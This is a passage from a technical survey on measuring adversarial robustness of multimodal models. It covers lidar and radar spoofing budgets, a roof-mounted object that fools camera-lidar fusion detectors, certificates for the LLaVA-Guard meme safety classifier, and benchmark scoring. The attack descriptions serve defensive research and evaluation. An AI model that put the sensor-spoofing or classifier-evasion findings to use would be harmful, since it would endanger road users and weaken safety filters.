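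The budget also depends on which lidar is attacked. Among nine lidar models, an attacker could place points in a chosen pattern on only one, the VLP-16. Earlier studies had assumed that attackers could do this, but nearly all of them relied on the VLP-16. Newer models vary the timing of their pulses, which makes precise placement harder, although Sato and colleagues still found a way to remove objects from these models' scans. Replacing the lidar may therefore do more for safety than retraining the detector.

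Comparing such attacks with attacks on a camera requires a common measure of effort. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes one that car makers use. The measure sorts attacks into four classes, from low to very high effort. One way to determine the class uses five factors, including the time an attack takes and what the attacker knows about the component. The budget for each sensor could then be the largest change an attacker can cause at the same level of effort.

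This would give a rough match at best, because attacks in the same class can differ widely in cost. Costs also rise in steps, so the exchange rate between two kinds of attack depends on how much the attacker spends. Suppose a device that creates 200 false points costs $1,000, one that creates 6,000 costs $3,000, and a printed panel that confuses a camera costs $100 per square metre. An attacker with $1,000 can afford 200 points or 10 square metres, so a square metre is worth 20 points. An attacker with $3,000 can afford 6,000 points or 30 square metres, so a square metre is worth 200 points.

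These costs change with equipment and are hard to measure. Published attacks show only what researchers have managed, and a criminal group may be able to do more. Still, someone defending a car has to deal with the equipment that exists, and a limit of 0.3 m on every point doesn't account for that equipment. A budget based on capability is useful if it specifies the device, the lidar model and the year. Old results need retesting when better equipment appears.

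### One object for both sensors

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) avoid separate camera and lidar budgets by putting a single object on the roof of a car. A simulator computes the pixels and lidar points the object would produce and those it would hide. The attacker optimizes the object's shape and colours, and the same object has to work on every car in the dataset.

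The limits now apply to the object. Its surface may extend at most 0.8 m from the centre in each horizontal direction and 0.5 m vertically, and a penalty favours smooth shapes. Once the attacker has chosen an object, geometry determines its effect on both sensors, so there is no need to decide how much perturbation in one sensor's data equals a given amount in the other's.

To see which sensor carried the failures, Tu and colleagues also optimized the object using only its effect on one sensor's branch of the detector, while still showing it to both sensors. An attack succeeds if the detector misses a car that it had found before or reports one that does not exist:

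| Detector | Object optimized for | Success on KITTI (%) | Success on XENITH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | nothing (random object) | 7.64 | 9.17 |
| Camera and lidar | lidar | 10.11 | 15.33 |
| Camera and lidar | camera | 28.43 | 49.59 |
| Camera and lidar | both | 34.68 | 49.76 |
| Lidar only | lidar | 33.23 | 32.60 |

The camera accounts for most of the failures. On XENITH, a larger driving dataset, optimizing for the lidar as well added almost nothing.

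However, the object's limits may favour attacks on the camera, and different limits could narrow the gap. The object's shape has 486 coordinates, which must stay within the size limit, while its colours have 24,000 values that can vary over their whole range. The simulated lidar doesn't register colour. The simulator also leaves out reflective materials, which could give an attacker more influence over a real lidar.

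An object optimized for lidar fooled the lidar-only detector about a third of the time. Adding the camera made attacks through the lidar much less successful, but it also allowed attacks through the image. On XENITH, the fusion detector ended up easier to fool than the lidar-only one.

Adversarial training combined with a layer that removes noise from the image features reduced the attack's success rate on XENITH from 49.76% to 10.82%. Missed cars fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, but false detections of cars fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%. Many of the false detections appeared far from the object because the detector had attached the object's image features to distant lidar points. Tu and colleagues attribute these errors partly to inaccurate matching of pixels to lidar points, which involves both sensors.

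### Certificates in degrees and metres

A physical change that affects several sensors at once can also define the budget of a robustness certificate. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors against a car ahead that turns by up to 30 degrees in either direction, or whose distance varies between 10 and 15 m. The attacker chooses one number, the angle or the distance, which determines both the image and the point cloud.

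The method uses randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and combines the model's outputs. Here the noise has standard deviation σₓ for pixels and σₚ for point coordinates, and the output is the median of the detector's confidence that there is a car. Huang and colleagues evaluate the detector on a fine grid of angles, 0.1 degrees apart. Let Mₓ be the largest L2 distance between the image at any angle and the nearest image on the grid, and Mₚ the same for the point cloud. At every angle, the median confidence is then at least the lowest value on the grid of the percentile

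q = Φ( −√( Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ² ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if Mₓ/σₓ is 0.6 and Mₚ/σₚ is 0.8, the square root is 1 and q is 0.16. If the 16th percentile of the confidence is above 0.8 at every angle on the grid, the detector will report the car with that confidence at every angle in between. To bound Mₓ and Mₚ, Huang and colleagues assume that the distortion between two neighbouring grid angles is largest at the ends, which they checked by experiment.

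In this formula, the ratio of the two noise levels again acts as an exchange rate between the sensors. Huang and colleagues set both noise levels to 0.25 in the rotation tests, which equates 64 brightness levels with 25 cm if pixels run from 0 to 1. This choice affects how much confidence the method can prove, but not which rotations it covers.

They tested four detectors on 62 simulated scenes for each kind of change. The table shows the percentage of scenes with a certificate for a detection with confidence above 0.8, followed by the percentage with a certificate for a box that overlaps the true one by more than half:

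| Detector | Sensors | Turn up to 10° | Turn up to 30° | Distance 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 27.4 / 0 |
| SECOND | lidar | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | both | 88.7 / 100 | 50.0 / 53.2 | 61.3 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

For the same physical turns of up to 10 degrees, the lidar detector looks weakest when judged by confidence, but the camera detector looks weaker when judged by box accuracy. The confidence result may be poor evidence about the sensors. Without smoothing, the lidar detector, SECOND, placed an accurate box in 96.8% of scenes under attack, but had confidence above 0.8 in only 19.4%. It could still find the car, and a lower confidence threshold might have changed the ranking.

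The noise also affected the detectors differently. Under attack, the smoothed SECOND never had confidence above 0.8, while smoothing raised the rate at which MonoCon exceeded that threshold from 58.1% to 80.7%. Some of the certified rates of zero reflect loose proofs. The smoothed MonoCon placed an accurate box in 82.3% of scenes under the strongest 10-degree attack tried, but the method could not certify any of those scenes.

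Huang and colleagues conclude that fusion models are more robust than single-sensor models. This holds for CLOCs, but FocalsConv has no certificates for distances of 10 to 15 m, where the camera-only detector has some.

### Camera blur and radar errors

Radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes and returns far fewer points than lidar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the robustness of radar and cameras by testing five fusion models on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to every part of the scene.

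The eight camera perturbations were three ordinary kinds of blur, four kinds of motion blur and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. For radar, Zhou and colleagues introduced errors of 50% to 200% in the measured depth, added false points equal to 10% to 50% of the original number, or removed 30% to 70% of the points. They changed one sensor at a time, at three preset strengths, and did not search for the most harmful change.

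They found that camera perturbations did far more damage in both tasks, and that even moderate ones caused severe failures. They attribute this to the models relying mainly on dense camera features and using radar as a supplement. The detectors typically propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match. The models also give less weight to low-confidence radar points, which keeps many false measurements out of the final prediction.

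Zhou and colleagues set the strength of blur by the size of the filter, and the strength of radar changes by a percentage. They do not compare these numbers across kinds of attack, but a conclusion about which sensor is more robust depends on how the strengths correspond. One check is to compare the mildest camera perturbation with the most harmful radar perturbation. The table gives the change in mean average precision for the two detectors and in mean absolute error for the three depth models, relative to the clean score in the same experiment:

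| Model | Score | Mildest bilateral blur | Strongest vertical motion blur | Radar depth error of 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | precision | −7% | −25% | −4% |
| CRN | precision | −6% | −25% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | error | +14% | +175% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | error | +50% | +412% | +13% |
| DORN | error | +23% | +333% | +17% |

For RADIANT, Cam&mmWave and DORN, even the mildest blur did more harm than the worst radar change, so the camera looks weaker than the radar however the tested strengths are paired. For CRN and RC-PDA, the order reverses. The comparison is approximate because the clean scores differ between the camera and radar experiments. CRN's clean precision, for example, was 0.473 in one and 0.575 in the other.

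Weakening the blur further would eventually make it less harmful than the radar errors in every model, so the ranking depends on the strengths chosen. But matching the strengths by ordinary sensor error would probably widen the gap, because dirt on a lens can blur an image in normal use, whereas a depth error of 200% could make a car 30 m away appear at 90 m. Matching by an attacker's effort might give a different result, since holding a lens in front of a moving car's camera may be harder than interfering with its radar from a distance.

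The detection results may understate the damage from blur, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera and the nuScenes cars have six cameras. At its strongest, each of the eight camera perturbations reduced RADIANT's precision from 0.363 on clean images to between 0.270 and 0.285. Such similar results suggest that the front camera was no longer contributing to detection, which would also explain why moderate blur did almost as much harm as strong blur.

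The radar results probably understate what an attacker could do. Adding 10% false points slightly improved the precision of both detectors, from 0.380 to 0.386 for RADIANT and from 0.575 to 0.582 for CRN, so a real attacker would not make that change. An attacker who knew how the models filter radar points could place false points where they match objects in the image, and the filtering would then offer less protection.

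Reliance on the camera is still a plausible explanation. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered the detectors' precision by less than 3% and raised the depth models' error by at most 4%, so the models seem to need little from the radar. Removing each sensor completely would test this without requiring a choice of perturbation strengths, but it would not measure the harm from false data. Adding 50% extra radar points lowered CRN's precision by 7%, more than twice the loss from removing 70% of the points.

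## Bounding the changes to several modalities together

A turning car changes the camera image and the lidar scan together, so a single angle can bound both changes. Changes to a picture and its caption have no such common cause, so an attacker can change one a lot and the other a little, or both by moderate amounts, and the tester has to decide which combinations the budget allows. Some joint constraints put all the changes on one scale. A recent type of certificate instead measures text changes in tokens and image changes in L2 distance, and bounds both at once.

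### Three shapes for a joint budget

Suppose the tester has already chosen exchange rates. Let uₘ = ‖δₘ‖/sₘ be the change in modality m on the common scale, where sₘ is the amount of change that counts as one unit. A budget ε can then limit the changes in three ways:

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Separate limits | each uₘ ≤ ε |
| Sum limit | u₁ + u₂ + … ≤ ε |
| Euclidean limit | √(u₁² + u₂² + …) ≤ ε |

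The full-budget attacker from the first section has a separate limit for each modality. So does the attacker in *Push-Pull* (2022), which targets systems that detect who is speaking in a video. Zhang and colleagues' weighted split is a sum limit, and the joint bounds for fusion models in the second section are Euclidean.

To compare the three, take a model whose loss rises by 6, 3 and 1 for each unit of change in its first, second and third modality, and set ε = 0.1. For small changes, the total increase in loss is approximately 6u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃. The attacker's best division depends on the constraint:

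| Constraint | Best division | Increase in loss | Increase with an even division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum limit | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Euclidean limit | 0.088, 0.044, 0.015 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Under a sum limit, the budget does the most harm in the most sensitive modality, so the attacker uses it all there. Under a Euclidean limit, a small change in another modality uses almost none of the budget, because the constraint squares it. The attacker therefore spreads the changes in proportion to the sensitivities. Dividing the budget evenly still raises the loss by less than the 0.6 that the attacker would get from putting it all into the first modality.

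These results follow from a general rule shown in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). A small attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Here, the dual norm is the sum of the sensitivities for separate limits (10), the largest sensitivity for a sum limit (6), and the Euclidean length of the sensitivities for a Euclidean limit (√46, or about 6.8).

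The shape can also change which defense looks better. Suppose a defense evens out the three sensitivities to 4 each. The increase in loss goes from 1.0 to 1.2 under separate limits, from 0.6 to 0.4 under a sum limit and from 0.68 to 0.69 under a Euclidean limit. The defense looks harmful, helpful and nearly irrelevant, respectively, although the exchange rates and ε are the same in all three tests.

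Separate limits are not always the most permissive, however, because a limit of 0.1 restricts changes differently under each constraint. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest adjusting each norm's budget to keep the typical change per input value the same. For three modalities, their rule raises the sum limit to 0.3 and the Euclidean limit to 0.17, so that both allow a change of 0.1 in every modality at once. The original model's loss can then rise by 1.8 under the sum limit, 1.17 under the Euclidean limit and 1.0 under separate limits, which reverses the order.

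The calculation leaves out interactions between modalities. If a model can answer correctly from either the picture or the caption alone, changing only one may have no effect, and an attacker would have to change both even under a sum limit. The attacker's goal can also favour spreading changes across modalities. *Band Together* studies attacks that promote a product to many users of a recommender system, and finds that different groups of users drive the gradients for images and for text. A sum limit would force the attacker to choose between these groups or promote the product less effectively to both.

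### Noise levels as an exchange rate

Some certificates contain an exchange rate that nobody chose as one, such as the ratio of COMMIT's two noise levels. Randomized smoothing of an ordinary classifier shows where this rate comes from. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the leading class wins a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, the most common answer cannot change as long as

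‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28.

Now suppose a model receives images with noise σ₁ and sound with noise σ₂. Divide all image values by σ₁ and all sound values by σ₂, and let the model multiply them back before it does anything else. Its answers stay the same, but the noise now has standard deviation 1 in both modalities, so the standard formula applies to the rescaled changes:

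‖δ₁‖²/σ₁² + ‖δ₂‖²/σ₂² < Φ⁻¹(p)².

If the size of one change is plotted against the size of the other, this region is part of an ellipse whose axes are proportional to σ₁ and σ₂. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) derived the same result for Gaussian noise in *ANCER*, using a limit on how fast the smoothed prediction can change. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) later proved it for many kinds of noise by rescaling, in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*.

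With σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 0.05 and p = 0.9, the certificate covers an image change of up to 0.32 if the sound is clean, or a sound change of up to 0.064 if the image is clean. With an image change of 0.20, it covers a sound change of up to 0.050. If the defender doubles the sound noise and p falls to 0.85 as a result, the limits for changing one modality alone become 0.26 for the image and 0.10 for the sound. The ratio of these limits is exactly σ₁/σ₂ in both cases. It would be the same for a model that ignores the sound, so it doesn't show which modality is weaker. MMCert's subsample sizes similarly determine how its counts trade off against each other.

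A single L2 radius for both modalities leaves out most of this region. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) shows that such a radius depends directly only on the smallest noise level. In the first example, the radius is 0.064 for both modalities, even though the image is better protected than the sound.

Eiras and colleagues propose two other ways to compare certificates. One certificate is better than another if its region contains the other's. If neither region contains the other, their volumes can be compared. Neither comparison depends on units, because rescaling the sound multiplies both volumes by the same factor. The paper converts the volume into a radius by taking its n-th root, where n is the total number of values. But volume gives more weight to inputs with more values. For a 224 × 224 colour image with one second of sound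 at 16 kHz, doubling the image noise raises the radius by 87% if p stays the same, while doubling the sound noise raises it by only 7%.

Noise levels can also be set according to what the attacker can change. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) adds noise only to the features of network traffic that an attacker controls directly, such as packet sizes, and not to features such as the size of the server's replies. The certificate then covers no changes to the features without noise. On one dataset, certified accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than with noise in every feature, when each model was trained on the same kind of noise used to test it.

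Li's features also show where Gaussian noise stops being useful. They include counts and yes-or-no flags, and one L2 limit covers them all after each is rescaled by its range. Changing a flag from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, and the median certified radii on two datasets were between 0.45 and 0.96, depending on the noise, so even the largest median doesn't cover one changed flag. The certificate covers only attackers who leave the flags alone, although flags are among the features they can set. Li calls it conservative for flags because, at the radii of up to 0.15 used to report results, an attacker cannot push a flag past the rounding point of 0.5.

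### A budget of token edits and image changes

One way to avoid this problem is to count the discrete changes and measure the continuous ones. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) does this within one kind of input. The attacker may change at most r parts of an input, such as pixels or the members of a social network, by a total of at most ε. The defense adds noise only to a random selection of the parts. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies network-traffic models against both continuous changes, such as delays, and discrete ones, such as inserted dummy packets.

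The hybrid randomized smoothing of Delattre and colleagues, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, applies the two limits to different modalities. Its budget (d, ε) allows at most d token edits in the text and an L2 change of at most ε in the image. The defense replaces each eligible token, with probability β, by a random one and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image. The smoothed score is the probability p that the model gives a particular verdict on a noisy copy of the input. The certificate must show that this score stays above a threshold τ for every change within the budget.

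The proof considers the worst model that could have the observed score. The likelihood ratio γ of a noisy copy is the copy's probability if the attacker has changed the input, divided by its probability if the input is clean. The worst model gives the right verdict on the copies with the lowest ratios, because these contribute to the clean score but are rare after the attack. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistical testing.

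Since the text noise and the image noise are independent, γ is the product of a text ratio γ₁ and an image ratio γ₂. Theorem 4.2 uses this to compute the worst case, where x₁ is the clean text, x₁′ is the altered text, z₁ is a noisy text and r is the size of the image change:

1. Find the clean probability that γ is at most some cut-off t:

   F(t) = Σ P(z₁ | x₁) · Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r)·log(t/γ₁(z₁)) ).

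   The sum runs over all noisy texts. Φ gives the probability that the image noise keeps the combined ratio below t.

2. Find the cut-off t* for which F(t*) = p. There is exactly one, because F rises continuously from 0 to 1. The worst model is right on the copies with ratios up to t*.

3. Compute the probability of those same copies after the attack:

   V = Σ P(z₁ | x₁′) · Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r)·log(t*/γ₁(z₁)) − r/σ ).

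4. Set r = ε. The proof shows that V never rises as the image change grows, so the largest allowed change is the worst.

5. Take the lowest V over all texts within d edits. The input has a certificate for (d, ε) if this value is above τ.

With the kinds of text noise that Delattre and colleagues use, the last step requires trying only one representative text per budget rather than every altered text, because the result depends only on how many tokens change. In practice, they replace p with a lower confidence bound estimated from 10,000 noisy copies.

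The Gaussian noise on the image simplifies the text part of the problem because it makes F continuous. With text alone, γ takes only certain values, so F rises in steps and may skip p. The worst model then has to be right on only a fraction of the copies with the same γ.

The theorem includes both older certificates as special cases. If the text doesn't change, γ₁ is always 1 and the worst-case score becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), the usual result for images. If the image change is negligible compared with the noise, the steps return and the result is the usual certificate for text. The joint formula is as tight as the older certificate in each case, so a tester who needs only one of them can still use it.

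### Why separate certificates do not combine

Limits certified separately for each modality do not guarantee that the model withstands changes up to both limits at once. A small example shows why. Suppose a defense blanks out each word with probability 0.8, instead of replacing it, and adds image noise with σ = 0.5. The model is right on 90% of the noisy copies of an input, and the threshold is one half.

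If the attacker changes one word, that word is visible in 20% of the copies. The model may get all of these wrong, but it still gets at least 70% of the copies right. If the attacker instead changes the image by 0.5, the model still gets at least Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%, of the copies right. The input is therefore certified against either change.

If the attacker makes both changes, the worst case is that all the model's original errors occur in copies where the word is blank. These make up 80% of all copies, and the model is right on 70 of those 80 percentage points, or 87.5% of the blank-word copies. The image change lowers that share to Φ(1.15 − 1), or 56%. The model may also be wrong on every copy where the word is visible, so it is only guaranteed to be right on 0.8 × 0.56, or 45%, of all copies, and there is no certificate against the two changes together.

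The underlying reason is given in Proposition 4.1 of Delattre and colleagues. The worst model's cut-off for the image ratio depends on which noisy text appears, so the model doesn't apply separate cut-offs to the text ratio and the image ratio. In the example, it classifies every clean copy with the word visible correctly, whatever the image noise, but only some of those with the word blank. Delattre and colleagues' counterexample has two possible noisy texts, one equally likely before and after the attack and the other M times as likely after it. If M is 10 and the image moves by one standard deviation of the noise, the image cut-off is 2.3 standard deviations lower for the second text than for the first.

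A tester can still combine the underlying probabilities, though not the two radii. After the image change, at least 61% of the copies are still classified correctly. Changing one word can lower that share by at most another 20 percentage points, so at least 41% remain correct. This bound is valid but looser than the 45% from the joint calculation. With one word changed, it would certify image changes up to 0.38, compared with 0.42 for the joint method.

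### What joint certification costs

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that judges whether a picture and its text are safe. They started from 400 of the hateful memes described earlier and took the 100 or so for which at least one method gave a nontrivial certificate. The first text budget covers only tokens added after the caption, and the results are averages:

| Certificate | Image radius | Added tokens |
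|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid | 3.76 with one added token | 3.07 |

Protecting against one added token therefore reduces the image radius from 3.99 to 3.76, or about 6%. In a 224 × 224 image with values from 0 to 1, a change of 3.99 spread evenly is 2.6 brightness levels per value, and a change of 3.76 is 2.5 levels.

The loss is much larger when the joint guarantee covers edits anywhere in the text. The average text budget falls from 1.02 tokens for the text-only certificate to 0.33. Since budgets are whole numbers, at least two thirds of the memes have no joint guarantee against even one edit. One reason is the noise that the defense adds. At β = 0.25 and σ = 1, the smoothed model kept 91% accuracy when the noise affected only added tokens, but 33% when it could replace any word of the caption.

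Certified accuracy falls as either budget grows. With three added tokens and an image change of 0.5, it was 38% at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1. With five or more added tokens, it was close to zero even for tiny image changes. Larger image noise extended the certificates to larger image changes but lowered certified accuracy for small ones.

The text noise has a similar trade-off:

| β | Memes with a certificate | Mean text budget |
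|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 8.00 |

The last row probably understates the text budget. Eight tokens was the largest budget considered, so an average of exactly 8.00 suggests that every certified meme reached the maximum. At β = 1, the defense replaces every added token with a random one, so it hardly matters what the attacker wrote. Discarding that part of the text produces the large budget, but it also makes the model lose its certificate on more than half of the memes.

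All these results also depend on the threshold, τ = 0.000046, far below the usual one half. With σ = 1, a meme that the model flags in only half of its noisy copies has an image-only radius of 3.91 at this threshold and zero at the usual one, so the radii shouldn't be compared with those of ordinary image classifiers. Delattre and colleagues consider the low threshold conservative for safety, because the system treats an input as unsafe at the slightest sign. That is reasonable if missing unsafe memes is the main concern, but their main test includes only memes that the model flags, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones the system would also flag.

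A second test uses a linear classifier on ADULT, a dataset for predicting income from census records that contain both numbers and categories. The budget limits the L2 change in the standardized numbers and how many categories change. With no changed categories, more than 30% of the records had a certificate for a numerical change of 1.9 standard deviations, but with two changed categories, no record had a certificate beyond 0.75. Delattre and colleagues describe this test as a sanity check, but it shows that the method isn't specific to text and images.

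### The budget frontier

For each text budget d, the hybrid method finds the largest image change ε that the certificate covers. Together, these pairs form a frontier. The earlier example with blanked words gives one for model A, which has image noise of 0.5 and is right on 90% of the noisy copies. Suppose model B has the same text noise but image noise of 0.3, and is right on 95%:

| Words changed | Image radius, model A | Image radius, model B |
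|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 3 | no certificate | no certificate |

The frontier shows how much each model's image radius shrinks when the model must also withstand one more changed word. For model A, protection against the first word reduces the radius by 0.22, and protection against the second reduces it by another 0.30. These figures are exchange rates in the sense that they describe how much image protection a defended model gives up for more text protection. They don't mean that changing a word and changing the image by 0.22 are equally noticeable, or equally hard for an attacker.

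This lets a tester compare defenses without first deciding how much pixel change is equivalent to changing one word. If one model's frontier were higher at every text budget, its certificates would be better under any such conversion. Here the frontiers cross, because model A has the larger radius for attackers who change at most one word and model B has the larger radius for those who change two. A single score would reflect only one of these cases or average them, but with the frontiers, someone who knows the likely attacker can choose which case matters.

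Each frontier describes a model at one setting of the noise levels β and σ, which the defender chooses. A fair comparison would therefore require tuning both for each model or showing several frontiers. The frontier also doesn't identify the weaker modality, because its two axes have different units.

Computing the frontier is also slow. For 10,000 noisy copies of one meme, Delattre and colleagues needed about 500 seconds on an H100, a processor for AI workloads, compared with 156 seconds for an image-only certificate. Running the model takes nearly all of this time, and the formulas take less than a second. A shortcut reduced the time to 44 seconds but lowered the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the text budget from 1.48 to 1.23.

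The bounds may be far below the true limits because the proof considers the worst model with the same score on clean inputs as the real one. The real model may make its errors where they are much less useful to an attacker. Knowing how quickly the real model's output can change might tighten the bounds. Until then, a steep drop in the frontier may result as much from the proof's worst case as from the real model.

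The certificate also covers only a yes-or-no verdict. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes certification as best suited to individual perception components and says that certifying fusion together with text generation remains difficult. The memes were also a selected set. In MM-SafetyBench, a broader collection of 1,680 examples, only 7.5% were unsafe solely because of the combination of picture and text. The method still worked on this small subset without any retuning, with average certified budgets of 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37.

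## Scoring robustness against reference models and over a range of budgets

The normalizations described so far convert the budgets themselves, using ranges, norms, counts, human judgement or physical quantities. Researchers can instead leave each budget in its own units and normalize by the attack's effect on a reference model. They can set the budgets so that the reference model loses the same accuracy in every modality, or they can keep the existing budgets and divide a defense's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy known to be achievable against that attack.

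### Budgets that do equal damage

To match image and audio budgets, a tester picks a target accuracy, say 60%, and raises the image budget until attacks reduce the reference model's accuracy to that target. The tester then does the same for audio. If accuracy falls to 60% at 4 brightness levels for images and 100 sample units for audio, one brightness level is equivalent to 25 sample units.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, matched eight image attacks in this way, including attacks that warp the picture or add fog or snow. Their reference for each attack was the best model they could get by adversarial training against it. They measured the reference accuracy at a series of doubling budgets, then kept the six whose accuracies came closest to those under L-infinity attacks. For Gabor noise, a kind of synthetic texture, they chose six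 of ten budgets from 6.25 to 3,200. The range started where the attack began to lower the trained model's accuracy and ended where accuracy fell below 25% or the images confused people.

The method fails if the reference model hardly uses one of the modalities. On Kinetics-Sounds, one of the models described earlier lost less than one percentage point when attackers changed the sound. Bringing that model down to 60% through the sound alone might take an enormous budget or be impossible.

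### Dividing by the best reachable accuracy

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, leave the budgets alone and adjust the scores. Their leaderboard ranks 16 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. All nine types attack images, but they have the same problem as modalities, since their budgets include L-p norms, pixel shifts, colour changes and distances in a network's features. If acc(h, P) is the accuracy of model h under attack P, and acc*(P) is the best accuracy that any model can reach under P, the competitiveness ratio for that attack is

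100 · acc(h, P) / acc*(P).

One leaderboard averages this ratio over all the attacks, and the other uses the lowest ratio. Dividing by acc* prevents a single very hard attack from determining every model's worst score.

Nobody knows acc*, so Dai and colleagues estimate it. For each attack, they train three ResNet-18 networks directly against it and average their accuracies. A defense with a larger network can therefore score above 100. If adversarial training works poorly against one type of attack, the estimate is too low and every defense looks good against that type. Likewise, if researchers had better training methods for images than for audio, the ratio would make audio models look more robust than they are.

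The highest average ratio on the leaderboard is 67.76, but the highest worst-case ratio is 3.30. Warping attacks are among the hardest for these defenses, none of which trained on them. The low ratios show that the defenses do much worse than a network trained on warping, but not that warping is the most harmful attack.

The ratio and raw accuracy can rank defenses differently. Take two invented defenses, a hard attack with a best reachable accuracy of 20% and an easier one with 80%:

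| Invented defense | Accuracy, hard attack | Accuracy, easier attack | Worst accuracy | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 30% | 10% | 37.5 |
| Second | 8% | 60% | 8% | 40 |

The first defense ranks higher on worst accuracy, and the second on worst ratio. The rankings differed on the real leaderboard too. Dai and colleagues also tried dividing each model's lowest accuracy by the lowest acc*. Because that divisor is the same for every model, this ranks the models by raw worst-case accuracy. The same three models came out on top but in reverse order, with a model trained without any adversarial examples moving from third place to first. All three had ratios between 2.47 and 3.30, however, so each had nearly failed against at least one attack.

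A defense's average score also depends on whether its accuracies are divided by the reference accuracies before or after they are combined. Kang and colleagues add up a defense's accuracies over the six budgets of one attack and then divide by the summed reference accuracies, whereas Dai and colleagues divide first and then average the ratios. Suppose the best reachable accuracies, which serve as the reference, are 80% at a mild budget and 20% at a strong one. A defense with accuracies of 72% and 8% scores 80 by the first method and 65 by the second. A defense with 60% and 18% scores 78 and 82.5, so the two methods rank these defenses in opposite orders. On the actual leaderboard, the top three kept their order under both methods.

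### Areas between accuracy curves

*MultiBench* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to real differences in modality. The benchmark covers 15 datasets and ten modalities, and adds random noise instead of searching for the worst change. In each modality, the noise level σ runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For text, σ can be the probability of replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and for sound it can be the standard deviation of the added noise. Although the scale is shared, the effect of a given σ can depend on the data's units. On a waveform from −1 to 1, a standard deviation of 1 would drown out the recording, but on 16-bit samples it would be inaudible.

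The reference is a late-fusion model. Relative robustness is the area between the accuracy curves of the tested model f and the reference:

τ(f) = ∫ [ acc_σ(f) − acc_σ(reference) ] dσ.

Effective robustness is the signed area between the tested model's accuracy curve and the reference's, after the reference's curve is shifted to start at the tested model's clean accuracy. Relative robustness is the same area without the shift. Suppose the reference scores 70%, 50% and 30% at noise levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the tested model scores 80%, 56% and 32%. The tested model leads by 10, 6 and 2 points, so its relative robustness is 6 points. The shifted reference scores 80%, 60% and 40%, so the tested model's effective robustness is −4 points.

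Across the benchmark, models with higher clean accuracy tended to have higher relative but lower effective robustness. Liang and colleagues attribute the lower effective robustness to several accurate models losing accuracy faster as noise increases. The trend may be partly arithmetic, because if complete noise reduces every model to guessing, the model with the highest clean accuracy must lose the most.

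*Progressive Fusion for Multimodal Integration* (2022) uses the same area with a transformer as the reference, so its scores are not comparable with those of *MultiBench*. Within one modality, changing the reference shifts every model's relative robustness by the same amount, so their order stays the same. But the shift can differ between modalities, so a new reference can change which modality looks weakest.

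### Newer benchmarks

Work since 2025 still combines results from unmatched budgets. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) starts from a model trained against L-infinity attacks, trains it further on one type of attack at a time, and records the change in robust accuracy under every type. The changes add up to −0.355, which the paper treats as a sign of conflict between defenses. This sum gives a point lost under one attack the same weight as a point gained under another, although both depend on the budgets.

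Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models that control a robot arm using camera images, a written instruction and, in some cases, proprioception, the robot's readings of its own position. They applied 22 kinds of disturbance at three severities each and divided each model's success rate by its success rate without disturbances. This makes models with different clean scores easier to compare, but it cannot change which input looks weakest, because the divisor is the same for all of a model's inputs. Which input looks weakest depends on the severities, which the researchers set separately for each kind of disturbance. The strongest settings include camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, corruption of 24% of the characters in the instruction and errors of 0.05 radians in the joint angles.

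### The reference model decides the answer

Matching budgets by equal damage is circular if the aim is to find the weakest modality. The reference model has no weakest modality, because the tester chose the budgets to make it lose the same accuracy in each. Another model's weakest modality is then weak only relative to the reference. In this table of invented accuracies, all three models score 90% on clean inputs:

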